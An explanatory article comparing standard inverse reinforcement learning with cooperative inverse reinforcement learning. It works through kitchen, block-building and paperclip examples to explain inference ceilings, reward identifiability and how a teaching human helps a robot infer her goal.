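# Standard and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: does it help when the human knows the robot is still learning?

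## Two ways for a robot to learn what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful for building household robots and software assistants because people are bad at writing down what they want, but their actions reveal much of it.

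Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as though no robot were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption and treats the person and the robot as a team. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later authors also call an assistance game, the two share one reward function, which only the human knows. The human therefore has a reason to choose actions that show the goal, and the robot has a reason to interpret them that way. How much the team gains from this depends partly on the mathematics and partly on how real people behave around robots.

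### Rewards, policies and beliefs

Suppose a woman comes into her kitchen wanting either coffee or tea, and a robot is there to help. She does one job and then the robot does one. She can fill the kettle, which both drinks need, or grind coffee beans, which only coffee needs. The robot can fetch the coffee pot or the teapot. She is in a hurry, so one wasted job means no drink before she leaves.

The *state* is the condition of the kitchen at a given moment, including whether the kettle is full, whether the beans are ground, and which pot is on the counter. The *reward function* gives 1 if the drink the woman wants is ready in time and 0 otherwise. Researchers write θ for the part of the reward function that the robot does not know, in this case the drink. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with fixed probabilities. The *value* of a policy is the total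 reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor. The value of a single action is the reward to expect from taking it now and acting sensibly afterwards. If the woman is alone in the kitchen and wants coffee, filling the kettle and grinding beans each have a value of 1, because she can do them in either order. If she wants tea, filling the kettle has a value of 1 and grinding beans has a value of 0.

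The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. Say it starts at 50% coffee and 50% tea. When it sees her do something, it applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have done what she just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. To do this the robot needs a model of how she chooses. The usual choice is to treat her as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of an action a in state s grows with the exponential of its value Q:

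P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

The number β sets how reliably she picks good actions. At zero she acts at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action, or splits her choices evenly if several are equally good. When β is 2, a woman who wants tea fills the kettle 88% of the time, and one who wants coffee does so half the time. If the robot sees her grind beans, it puts the probability that she wants coffee at 81%. If it sees her fill the kettle, it puts the probability that she wants tea at 64%. Raising β moves the 81% towards 100%, but the 64% never rises above two thirds.

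### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two silent assumptions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is always zero, no action is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

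Later versions kept the ambiguity and assigned probabilities to the possible reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) began with a prior over reward functions and updated it on the expert's actions with the Boltzmann formula above. They also proved that a learner who must act on such a belief, and who will learn nothing more, does best by optimising the average reward function under it. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a stationary policy, which does not change with time or with earlier actions and observations. Stationarity lets the learner treat each observed action as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities together, but it rules out an expert who changes the demonstration after seeing that the learner has misunderstood.

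Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. Where outcomes are deterministic, a path's probability in their model grows exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that works action by action gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched about 79% of the distance driven.

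Those drivers were trying to get somewhere. They had no reason to drive in a way that would teach an algorithm, and the algorithm was not helping them drive. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that IRL implicitly assumes that the robot is a passive observer and that the human acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Both assumptions are reasonable for taxi traces. Neither fits the kitchen, where the robot is supposed to be fetching things and the woman knows it is there.

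Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had illustrated a related problem with coffee. A robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would end up trying to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human easily fixes this. The harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A person teaching a pupil would explain the steps, point out where the spare supplies are and say what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The pupil might ask about a button, or try making a cup and get it wrong. None of this is optimal coffee-making, so an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour does not allow for it.

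### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions that the players take in it. The definition has these elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, visible to both players | Kettle, beans and pots |
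| A^H | The human's actions | Fill the kettle, grind beans |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Fetch the coffee pot, fetch the teapot |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Grinding turns whole beans into ground ones |
| Θ | The possible goals; the true one, θ, never changes and only the human sees it | Coffee or tea |
| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive | 1 if the right drink is ready in time |
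| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and goal, known to both players | Clean kitchen, even odds on the drink |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, if only the deadline matters |

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. In the original definition they choose simultaneously. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a version in which the human moves first and the robot responds, as in the kitchen. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most discounted reward on average over the possible goals. Each policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, but because θ is the only private information, there is always an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends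 only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's policy depends only on those and θ itself.

If the human knows the common prior P₀, which gives the probabilities the robot started with, and has watched the same events, she can compute the robot's belief at any moment and foresee what it will conclude from her next action. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found it strange that both players should know a probability distribution over θ, when the human presumably just has a goal, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's prior belief. That reading makes sense for the robot, but the human must still know or guess the robot's prior, which a real person can do only roughly.

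The word "solution" involves a second idealisation. The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say explicitly that finding this pair is a separate problem from getting two independent actors to arrive at it, particularly when several pairs are equally good and each actor might choose a policy from a different pair.

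The person has a reason to teach because she and the robot share a reward, even though the definition doesn't reward teaching itself. In the kitchen example, suppose the woman wants coffee and the robot assumes that she acts as if alone and makes no mistakes. If she fills the kettle, the robot assigns tea a probability of two thirds and fetches the teapot, and both score 0. If she grinds beans, the robot fetches the coffee pot and both score 1. The two jobs were worth the same to her when she was alone, but now they affect what the robot does next, so she prefers grinding beans because it gets her the coffee she wants.

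This sets CIRL apart from the older study of optimal teaching, where the goal is for the pupil to learn. In a CIRL game, the human teaches only as far as it increases the reward she and the robot share. If the robot is already on its way to the right pot, she has no reason to tell it more. If sending a clearer signal means giving up some reward, she should send it when the robot's better help makes up for the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this happens in some games.

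### What "standard IRL" means on a shared task

Standard inverse reinforcement learning was built for passive observers, so it has to be adapted before it can be compared with CIRL on a task where the robot helps. In the version Malik and colleagues used for their comparison on a simulated cooking task, the human knows her goal and solves a one-player version of the task, planning as if she were alone. The robot watches her actions, updates its belief about her goal, and chooses its own actions by solving a POMDP.

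A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. A designer specifies one by listing the states, the agent's actions and possible observations, the probabilities that link them, the reward and the discount factor. The agent keeps a belief about the hidden part of the state and works out a conditional plan, which names an action to take now and a further action for each possible later observation. In the kitchen, the hidden part is the drink and the observations are the woman's jobs. The woman is part of the environment, and the method assumes that her behaviour is fixed. If she adjusts her actions to what the robot intends to do, the robot's environment changes with its own plan and, as Malik and colleagues point out, the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

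A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is held fixed. If the human behaves as an expert in isolation, the robot's best response is to infer the goal with IRL and then act on it. But once the robot responds this way, behaving as if alone may no longer be the human's best response, as the example of the woman with the coffee beans showed.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), published two years before CIRL, describes a model that falls between passive IRL and the full game. In its hidden-goal Markov decision process, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and then takes turns with an assistant that can see everything except the goal. Unlike the robot in passive IRL, the assistant can act from the start, though it may do nothing on a given turn, and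 it aims to maximise the person's total reward. The person, however, follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state of the world and the goal. If the assistant has already filled the kettle, she will notice and do something else, but she does not consider what it believes. Fern and colleagues do not require this policy to be optimal, and they propose learning it from the person's behaviour. A learned policy could therefore include some habits of teaching, provided they do not vary with how much the assistant has already understood.

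CIRL differs from passive IRL in several ways at once. The robot acts while it is still learning. The human plans around both the robot's help and its uncertainty about her goal, and the robot interprets her actions knowing that she does. But someone might count on the help and forget the uncertainty, as people do with a partner they have lived with for years. For example, she might fill the kettle and leave the beans and the pot to the robot, without considering that it may not know she wants coffee. Such a team gains from sharing the work even without any teaching. When a CIRL pair outscores an IRL pair, some of the margin may therefore come from this division of labour, and we can't tell how much from the score alone.

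Published comparisons also differ in which of these things they vary. Malik and colleagues let the robot act in both conditions and changed the human's behaviour and the robot's model of her together. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment, the robot watched a demonstration and then took over. It ran the same IRL algorithm in every condition, and only the demonstrator's behaviour changed.

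### Four pairings of human and robot

An *oblivious* human, sometimes called literal, pursues the goal as if no robot were learning from or responding to her. A *teaching*, or pedagogic, human chooses actions partly to inform the robot about the goal. A *literal* robot interprets the human's actions by assuming she is oblivious, and a *pragmatic* robot assumes she is teaching.

Lazarski and Fisac define each of these four players in terms of the previous one, starting with a "solipsistic" human, who maximises her own reward alone. The "naïve" robot updates its belief on the assumption that it is watching her. The pedagogic human works out how the naïve robot would respond to each action she might take, and includes that response in the action's value. The pragmatic robot then updates its belief as though it were watching the pedagogic human. More players could be added indefinitely, but Lazarski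 and Fisac show that the players reach a best outcome by this point in the class of games they study.

There are four pairings, because either kind of human can work with either kind of robot. The table shows the result of each one in the kitchen example, assuming that coffee and tea are equally likely, the woman makes no mistakes, and the robot fetches the pot for the more likely drink.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
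|---|---|---|
| **Oblivious human** | Right pot 75% of the time. After seeing the kettle filled, the robot puts tea at two thirds, which is accurate. | Right pot 75% of the time. After seeing the kettle filled, the robot is certain of tea, and wrong one time in three. |
| **Teaching human** | Right pot every time. After seeing the kettle filled, the robot still puts tea at only two thirds. | Right pot every time. After seeing the kettle filled, the robot is certain of tea, and correct. |

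In every failure in the top row, a woman who wants coffee happens to start with the kettle, and the robot fetches the teapot. The teaching human prevents this by always starting with the beans when she wants coffee. In this small case, the whole improvement comes from her behaviour, and how the robot interprets her actions affects only how sure it is of what she wants.

That changes if the robot starts with a strong expectation. Suppose the woman wants tea, but the robot starts out 80% sure she wants coffee. She fills the kettle, which is the only useful step she can take toward making tea. The literal robot reasons that people who want coffee fill the kettle half the time, so it is still 67% sure she wants coffee and fetches the coffee pot. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have ground the beans if she had wanted coffee, so it fetches the teapot.

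## What the actions of an oblivious person cannot tell the robot

The literal robot would have fetched the coffee pot no matter how carefully the woman who wanted tea had acted. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a literal robot's belief reaches a limit, which they call an inference ceiling, whenever every good action under the person's true goal is also good under a rival goal.

### Deriving the ceiling

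Suppose the robot is considering two goals and assigns prior probability b to the true one. In the current state, k actions are optimal for the true goal. All k are also optimal for the rival goal, which has m optimal actions in total. The robot sees the person take one of the k shared actions.

A literal robot works out how likely that action was under each goal from the Boltzmann formula. As β grows, a person with the true goal divides her choices evenly among her k best actions, so the probability of the one the robot saw approaches 1/k. For a person with the rival goal it approaches 1/m. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief in the true goal:

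(b/k) / (b/k + (1−b)/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·(1−b))

The same result is simpler to state in odds, the belief in the true goal divided by the belief in the rival. One observation multiplies the odds by m/k. A tea drinker has one good first job and a coffee drinker has two, so a full kettle doubles the odds on tea. In the kitchen, even odds become 2 to 1, which gives the limit of two thirds. With a prior of 20%, odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 4, so the limit is one third.

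More rational behaviour does not raise the upper bound on the robot's belief, because it does not help rule out the rival hypothesis. A coffee drinker fills the kettle half the time at every value of β, since both jobs are worth the same to her. β only changes how reliably a tea drinker fills it. If a robot starts with a 20% belief that a person drinks tea and then sees her fill the kettle, its belief stays at 20% when it thinks people choose at random, rises to 31% when β is 2, and rises to 33%, the upper bound, when tea drinkers never make a mistake. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, traces the bound to the assumption that the human acts in isolation while the robot passively observes.

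The formula gives the belief that the robot approaches as β grows without limit. In the kitchen, the belief approaches that value from below. In a task with many more actions, a moderate β can put the belief above it. This happens if the rival goal makes many other actions almost as good as the one the robot saw, because a slightly careless person with that goal would then seldom pick that action. As she becomes more careful, she picks it more often and the robot's belief falls back toward the formula's value.

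Lazarski and Fisac extend the result to any number of goals. For each goal that makes the observed action a best choice, the robot divides the prior probability by the number of best actions for that goal. It sets every other goal to zero, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose the woman might also want instant noodles, which she can start in three equally good ways, one of them being to fill the kettle. If the three goals begin equally likely, a full kettle leaves tea at 55%, coffee at 27% and noodles at 18%. Adding noodles has lowered the maximum probability for tea from two thirds to 55%.

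### Building the wrong shape

In Lazarski and Fisac's own example, a human and a robot take turns placing four blocks to make one of two Tetris shapes. The human doesn't mind where the structure stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright. She places the first block and the robot puts the second on top of it, which suits both shapes. Each player then has one block left to place. The L shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs both at the side.

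If she wants the other shape, her only good move is to place a block at the side, so k is 1. Someone who wanted the L shape could start at the side or on top, so m is 2. The ceiling is therefore 2b/(1+b), where b is the robot's prior belief in the other shape.

The team earns 1 for each block in the right place and loses 1 for each block in the wrong place. After she places her block at the side, the robot should place its block there too if it thinks the other shape is more likely than not, and on top otherwise. If b is 0.2, the ceiling on that probability is 0.4/1.2, or one third. At one third, the expected team reward is 0.67 for a second block at the side and 1.33 for a block on top, so the robot places its block on top and completes the L.

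She could put her block on top instead, but only the L shape calls for that, so the robot becomes certain of the L and adds the side block. Either way the team gets the L and scores 0 instead of 2. The same happens for any prior below one third, where the ceiling lies under one half. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot short-term incorrigible, because the human can do nothing at that step to correct it.

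The threshold depends on how the designer counts actions. Lazarski and Fisac treat placements that differ only by a rotation as a single action, because Boltzmann models otherwise give more total probability to a kind of action that comes in more versions. Suppose the robot instead counted the four sides of the tower separately. Someone who wanted the other shape would have four good moves, and someone who wanted the L would have five. A side block would then multiply the odds of the other shape by only 5/4, and from a prior of 0.2 the belief would reach 24% instead of 33%. The robot would build the wrong shape from any prior below four ninths. The human behaves the same way in both cases, so the ceiling depends partly on the robot's model of her.

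### Watching more than once

The ceiling applies to one observation. If the robot sees the same kind of choice several times, and the person chooses independently each time, each observation multiplies the odds by m/k. This table shows the effect when k is 1 and m is 2, as with the blocks.

| Prior belief in the true goal | Belief after one observation | Observations needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
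| 1% | 2% | 7 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 3 |
| 33⅓% | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 67% | 1 |

A robot that began at 20% and carried its belief over from one structure to the next would get the first one wrong, face a tie on the second, and build the third correctly. So in this task the ceiling only delays a literal robot. The delay still matters if the task happens only once or if the first mistake is serious.

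The doubling also assumes that people break ties at random. Suppose the woman wants coffee every day but always fills the kettle first, out of habit, and the robot sees only her first job each morning. If the robot starts at even odds, its odds on tea double every day. After ten mornings it is 99.9% sure she wants tea, so the extra data has made its estimate worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this as a general difficulty, because an IRL algorithm needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and no simple model is likely to capture how people actually behave.

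If the two goals have the same best actions, k equals m and the odds never change. In the building task, for example, position and direction don't matter, so there is only one kind of first move, and a robot could watch a thousand of them without learning which shape the person wants. If two goals have the same best actions in every state, the robot can't tell them apart however long it watches.

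### What unlimited watching leaves open

Goals like that are common. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already treated it as a key problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and later work has established exactly how large the set of such rewards is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that an observer watches someone long enough to learn her whole policy π, the exact probability of each action in each state, by counting her choices. They assume that she maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for keeping her choices random. Her choices are then much like Boltzmann-rational ones, with λ in place of 1/β.

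They prove that the observer can assign any value v(s) at all to each state and still find a reward function that explains everything she did:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n·k numbers, but the policy supplies only n·(k−1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. There is so much freedom because this leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on the differences in value between actions, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change behaviour.

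For example, suppose the woman is alone, wants coffee, and needs only to fill the kettle and grind the beans, in either order. The plain reward is 1 when the coffee is ready. A "kettle reward" also gives her half a point for filling the kettle while the beans are still whole, but takes half a point away when she then grinds them. Ignoring discounting, she earns a total of 1 in either order under both rewards. She therefore behaves the same way under both, and a robot watching her could not tell which one she has.

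For making coffee in that kitchen, this ignorance does no harm, since the same behaviour is best either way. It does harm if the kettle starts to leak and is always empty again a moment later. She would then have no reason to fill it under the plain reward, but under the kettle reward she would keep filling it all morning, gaining half a point each time and never losing it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards cannot be detected under several models of behaviour. Two kinds cannot be detected even when Boltzmann-rational behaviour is observed in full. The first is *potential shaping*, which adds reward when the person reaches a state and subtracts it when she leaves, as the kettle reward does. The second redistributes reward among the possible outcomes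 of one action without changing the average. This includes changing the reward for outcomes that never occur. In the original kitchen, filling the kettle always produced a full kettle, so her behaviour gave no information about the reward for filling one that stays empty.

This second freedom matters most when the robot applies what it has learned to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as the state and action. The result only limits what the data can guarantee, so a robot with sensible prior beliefs might still guess well.

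The robot learns even less from perfectly rational behaviour. If β is 2 and a tea drinker fills the kettle 88% of the time and grinds beans 12% of the time, a robot that knows β can infer from those frequencies that filling the kettle is worth 1 more to her than grinding beans. If she never makes a mistake, she fills the kettle every time, whether the difference is 1 or 100. With unlimited data, a person's occasional errors are useful to the robot because their frequency shows how strong her preference is.

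These limits are well established. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002 for models of how people choose among options over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and finds that in a fixed environment the reward can still be determined only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have zero probability.

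The robot can resolve this ambiguity by watching the person in more than one environment. Amin and Singh explored this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Cao and colleagues later proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward, except for an added constant, if their outcome probabilities or the person's discount factors in them differ in the right way. The constant never affects what she does. Watching the woman use the leaky kettle as well would show whether she enjoys filling it. But if the two environments are very alike, small errors in estimating her policy can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

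A robot that acts is part of the person's environment, so it can create some of this variety itself. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. For example, a ranger might plan patrols against a poacher without knowing the poacher's aims. They prove that in some games, a leader that sees responses to only one fixed policy cannot reliably find a good policy, whichever policy it fixes and however many responses it sees. No algorithm using only those responses can guarantee more than a one-half probability of avoiding a certain amount of loss.

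They then give an algorithm that varies the leader's policy to draw out the missing information. Its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can shrink the loss faster in the hardest games. The poacher isn't trying to teach anyone, so this improvement comes entirely from the learner.

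### What a teaching person could change

A person who teaches can often remove the inference ceiling. The ceiling exists because the robot expects someone with the rival goal to take the shared action one time in m. A pragmatic robot expects a coffee drinker to start with the beans, so the tea drinker benefits without changing her own actions. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a pragmatic robot's belief in the true goal approaches certainty as β grows, provided that no action is a best choice for two goals once a literal robot's response is taken into account. The block-building task meets this condition for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

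Teaching can correct a robot that thinks the true goal is unlikely, but not one whose designers left that goal off its list of possible goals. Such a robot gives the goal a prior probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the new evidence, so the probability stays at 0 whether the robot is literal or pragmatic.

A person who is teaching also needs different actions to choose from. She can't signal anything with the first block, because there is only one kind of first move. If there are two moves and three possible shapes, at least two shapes must share a move, so the robot can't tell all three apart after one turn. Lazarski and Fisac leave such games, where a single action is best for several goals, to future work. Sometimes two actions are equally good for both goals and leave the robot equally able to help. Their method then gives the person no reason to prefer either action,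 because a literal robot would learn nothing from either. She and the robot could still use the two actions as signals, but they would have to agree on a code beforehand.

A person has a reason to resolve an ambiguity like the kettle reward only if the shared task depends on it. If two rewards lead to the same best behaviour for the pair, she gains nothing by showing which is hers, so the ambiguity remains and does no harm until somebody uses the robot for something else. If that later use is part of the game from the start, she does have a reason to prepare the robot for it. In the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an expert's efficient route taught the robot where the highest reward was but little about the rest of the map. A person who is teaching can detour through places that an efficient route would miss, but she cannot demonstrate anything in a state that nobody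 can reach, so the reward there stays unknown.

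## Proofs that a person who helps the robot learn does better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that such a detour can be worthwhile. Let π^E be the policy of an oblivious human, whom they call an expert demonstrator, and let br(π) be the best response to a policy π. They show that in some games br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E, so the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to stop behaving like an expert. The proof is a single example, small enough to work through by hand.

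### Paperclips and staples

A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1−θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The robot starts out believing that every value of θ is equally likely. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The game then ends, and both players receive the value of everything they made.

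An oblivious human thinks only about her own two items. She makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above ½. At exactly ½, her three options are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½. It will learn nothing more, so it should do whatever is best for the average θ in that range, ¼. At ¼, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips when it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly ½ and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 and 90 of either item would be worth 45.

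Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. The table shows what happens after each of her choices.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Value of her items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert choice is to make two staples. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's, which is enough to prove the theorem. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the proof in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' supplementary material was sound, but anyone can check these three totals without relying on that proof.

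The same comparison shows exactly when she should teach. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1−θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. This equals the value of the staples when 92(1−θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), and the value of the paperclips when 92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these two values of θ, her best response is to make one of each.

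Her new policy doesn't fit the robot's assumption about her, but the robot's replies are still right. A pragmatic robot takes two staples to mean that θ is below 41/92, with an average of 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. It takes one of each to mean that θ is between the switching points, with an average of ½, and it still makes 50 of each. So the two policies are best responses to each other. As in the kitchen at even odds, all of the improvement comes from the human's behaviour.

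### How much the teaching is worth

With an oblivious human, the team earns 92 times whichever is larger, θ or 1−θ. All values of θ are equally likely, so the larger of the two averages ¾ and the team averages 69. Teaching changes the result only when θ is between the switching points, 41/92 and 51/92. The gain is almost 5 when θ is very close to ½ and falls in a straight line to zero at both points. The average gain is 25/92, the area under the graph of the gain, which is a triangle with a base of 10/92 and a height of 5. Teaching therefore raises the average from 69 to about 69.27, an increase of 0.4%.

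The gain is small because the robot was already doing nearly as well as it could. If it had known θ from the start, the human would have made two of whichever item she preferred, the robot would have made 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and the team would have averaged 69.28. Regret, the reward lost compared with that ideal, is 0.278 with the oblivious human and 0.006 with the teaching human, so teaching recovers about 98% of the reward lost because the robot didn't know θ.

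The gain depends on the numbers chosen. If the robot could make 65 of each item instead of 50, the same calculation gives an average gain of 4.35, or about 6%. If it could make 45 or fewer of each, she would have no reason to teach. Theorem 3 proves that teaching gives a better result in at least one game, but it doesn't set a minimum gain.

### Whether the human and the robot need different actions

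Another reviewer asked whether the expert's behaviour failed to be a best response because the human and the robot have different options in this game. We can test this by giving both players the same options.

If the robot, like the human, can make only two items, an oblivious human makes two of the item she prefers and the robot copies her. That gives four of her preferred item, the best they could do even if the robot knew θ. If instead the human has the robot's options, she makes 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips when it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. The robot copies her, and the result is again the best possible. The gain from teaching disappears in both versions, so the reviewer's suspicion was right about this game.

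Teaching can help only if the robot's situation differs from the human's, because a robot that faces the same choice with the same reward can simply copy her. In the original game, they have different actions available. An oblivious human who makes two items has no reason to make a mixed batch unless θ is exactly ½, so the robot can almost never learn from her ordinary behaviour that a mixed batch would be best.

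Teaching also helped in the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where the human and the robot took turns steering the same machine with the same moves. Their starting points differed, because the robot had to start from a random place on the map, where copying the human's route might not get it anywhere useful.

Teaching also helps in the block-building task. Both players add to one structure, placing each block at the side or on top, so the robot's best move depends on what the human has already placed. Suppose the robot initially considers the L shape and the other shape equally likely, and the other shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. If the human wants the L and places her block at the side, the literal robot gives the other shape a probability of two thirds and adds another side block, and the team scores 0. If she places her block on top, the robot infers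 that she wants the L, and the team scores 2. Someone working alone could build the L in either order, so an oblivious human who wants it picks at random and averages 1. She always scores 2 with the other shape, so her overall average is 1.5. A teaching human who wants the L always starts on top, which raises the overall average to 2.

That is an improvement of a third, with identical actions for both players. She only has to stop choosing at random between the two placements, and she loses nothing by doing so because they were equally good for building the L.

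### Teaching that costs nothing

Teaching alone does not help when the prior belief in the other shape is below one third, because the inference ceiling then keeps a literal robot building the L. Lazarski and Fisac show that one round of best responses solves this, in which the human teaches as a best response to the literal robot and the pragmatic robot then best-responds to that teaching human.

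The method relies on the human treating the literal robot as Boltzmann-rational, with its own reliability number β_R, when she imagines how it will reply. This means she expects it to sometimes pick a reply other than the one it thinks best.

Suppose the prior belief in the other shape is 20%, as before, and β_R is 1. The imagined robot then responds to a side block with another side block 34% of the time, although it expects less reward from doing so. It responds to a block on top with a side block 88% of the time. The human can use these probabilities to work out the reward she can expect from each placement.

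| Her placement | Value if she wants the other shape | Value if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Once she takes the robot's reply into account, she should place her block on top if she wants the L and at the side if she wants the other shape. Before that, a side block suited both shapes. A pragmatic robot that has done the same calculation can infer from a side block that she wants the other shape.

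The robot's confidence depends on how reliably it thinks she acts. A side block raises its belief in the other shape from 20% to 42% if her β is 2, 71% if β is 5, and 95% if β is 10, and the belief approaches certainty as β grows.

Lazarski and Fisac say an action has *pedagogic leverage* toward a goal when it is one of a teaching human's best choices for that goal and none of those choices is also a best choice for any other goal. In this task, the top block has leverage toward the L and the side block toward the other shape.

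When the prior is low, this leverage comes from the imagined mistakes. A literal robot that never made a mistake would finish the L after either placement, so the human would have no reason to prefer one placement, whichever shape she wanted, and the robot could learn nothing from her choice. If the literal robot might make a mistake, someone who wants the other shape does better to place her block at the side, where the mistake would complete her shape. When the prior is above one third, the leverage exists without any noise, as the example with even odds showed.

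The amount of noise in the imagined robot's replies also matters. The real robot has no such noise and always chooses the reply it expects to be best. If β_R is 10, the imagined robot replies to a side block with another side block only about once in 800 times, and the difference between the human's two options shrinks to about 0.0025. Even if her own β is 10, the pragmatic robot's belief rises only from 20% to 20.4%. Lazarski and Fisac prove that for priors below one third, her β must grow exponentially with β_R to keep the signal clear. If the imagined robot replies completely at random, someone who wants the L gains nothing by choosing the top block, and the pragmatic robot's belief rises no higher than the literal robot's ceiling. Their plots of belief against the human's reliability and against the prior use a β_R of 1.

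The human and the robot do not have to agree on this code in advance. Lazarski and Fisac compare it to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people reach without talking because it stands out, such as meeting at noon. Both players work out the code by reasoning from how someone would act alone. They must start from the same picture of that behavior and reason equally far, which is a lot to expect of a person who has never heard of the method.

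### What the 2026 theorem guarantees

The block-building task has a second useful property, which Lazarski and Fisac call *zero-cost pedagogy*. Signalling a goal loses no reward if the signalling action, followed by the best reply from a fully informed robot, earns as much as the team could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. A side block followed by another completes the other shape, and a top block followed by a side block completes the L. Both pairs score 2 and no pair of moves scores more, so the human loses nothing by signalling either goal.

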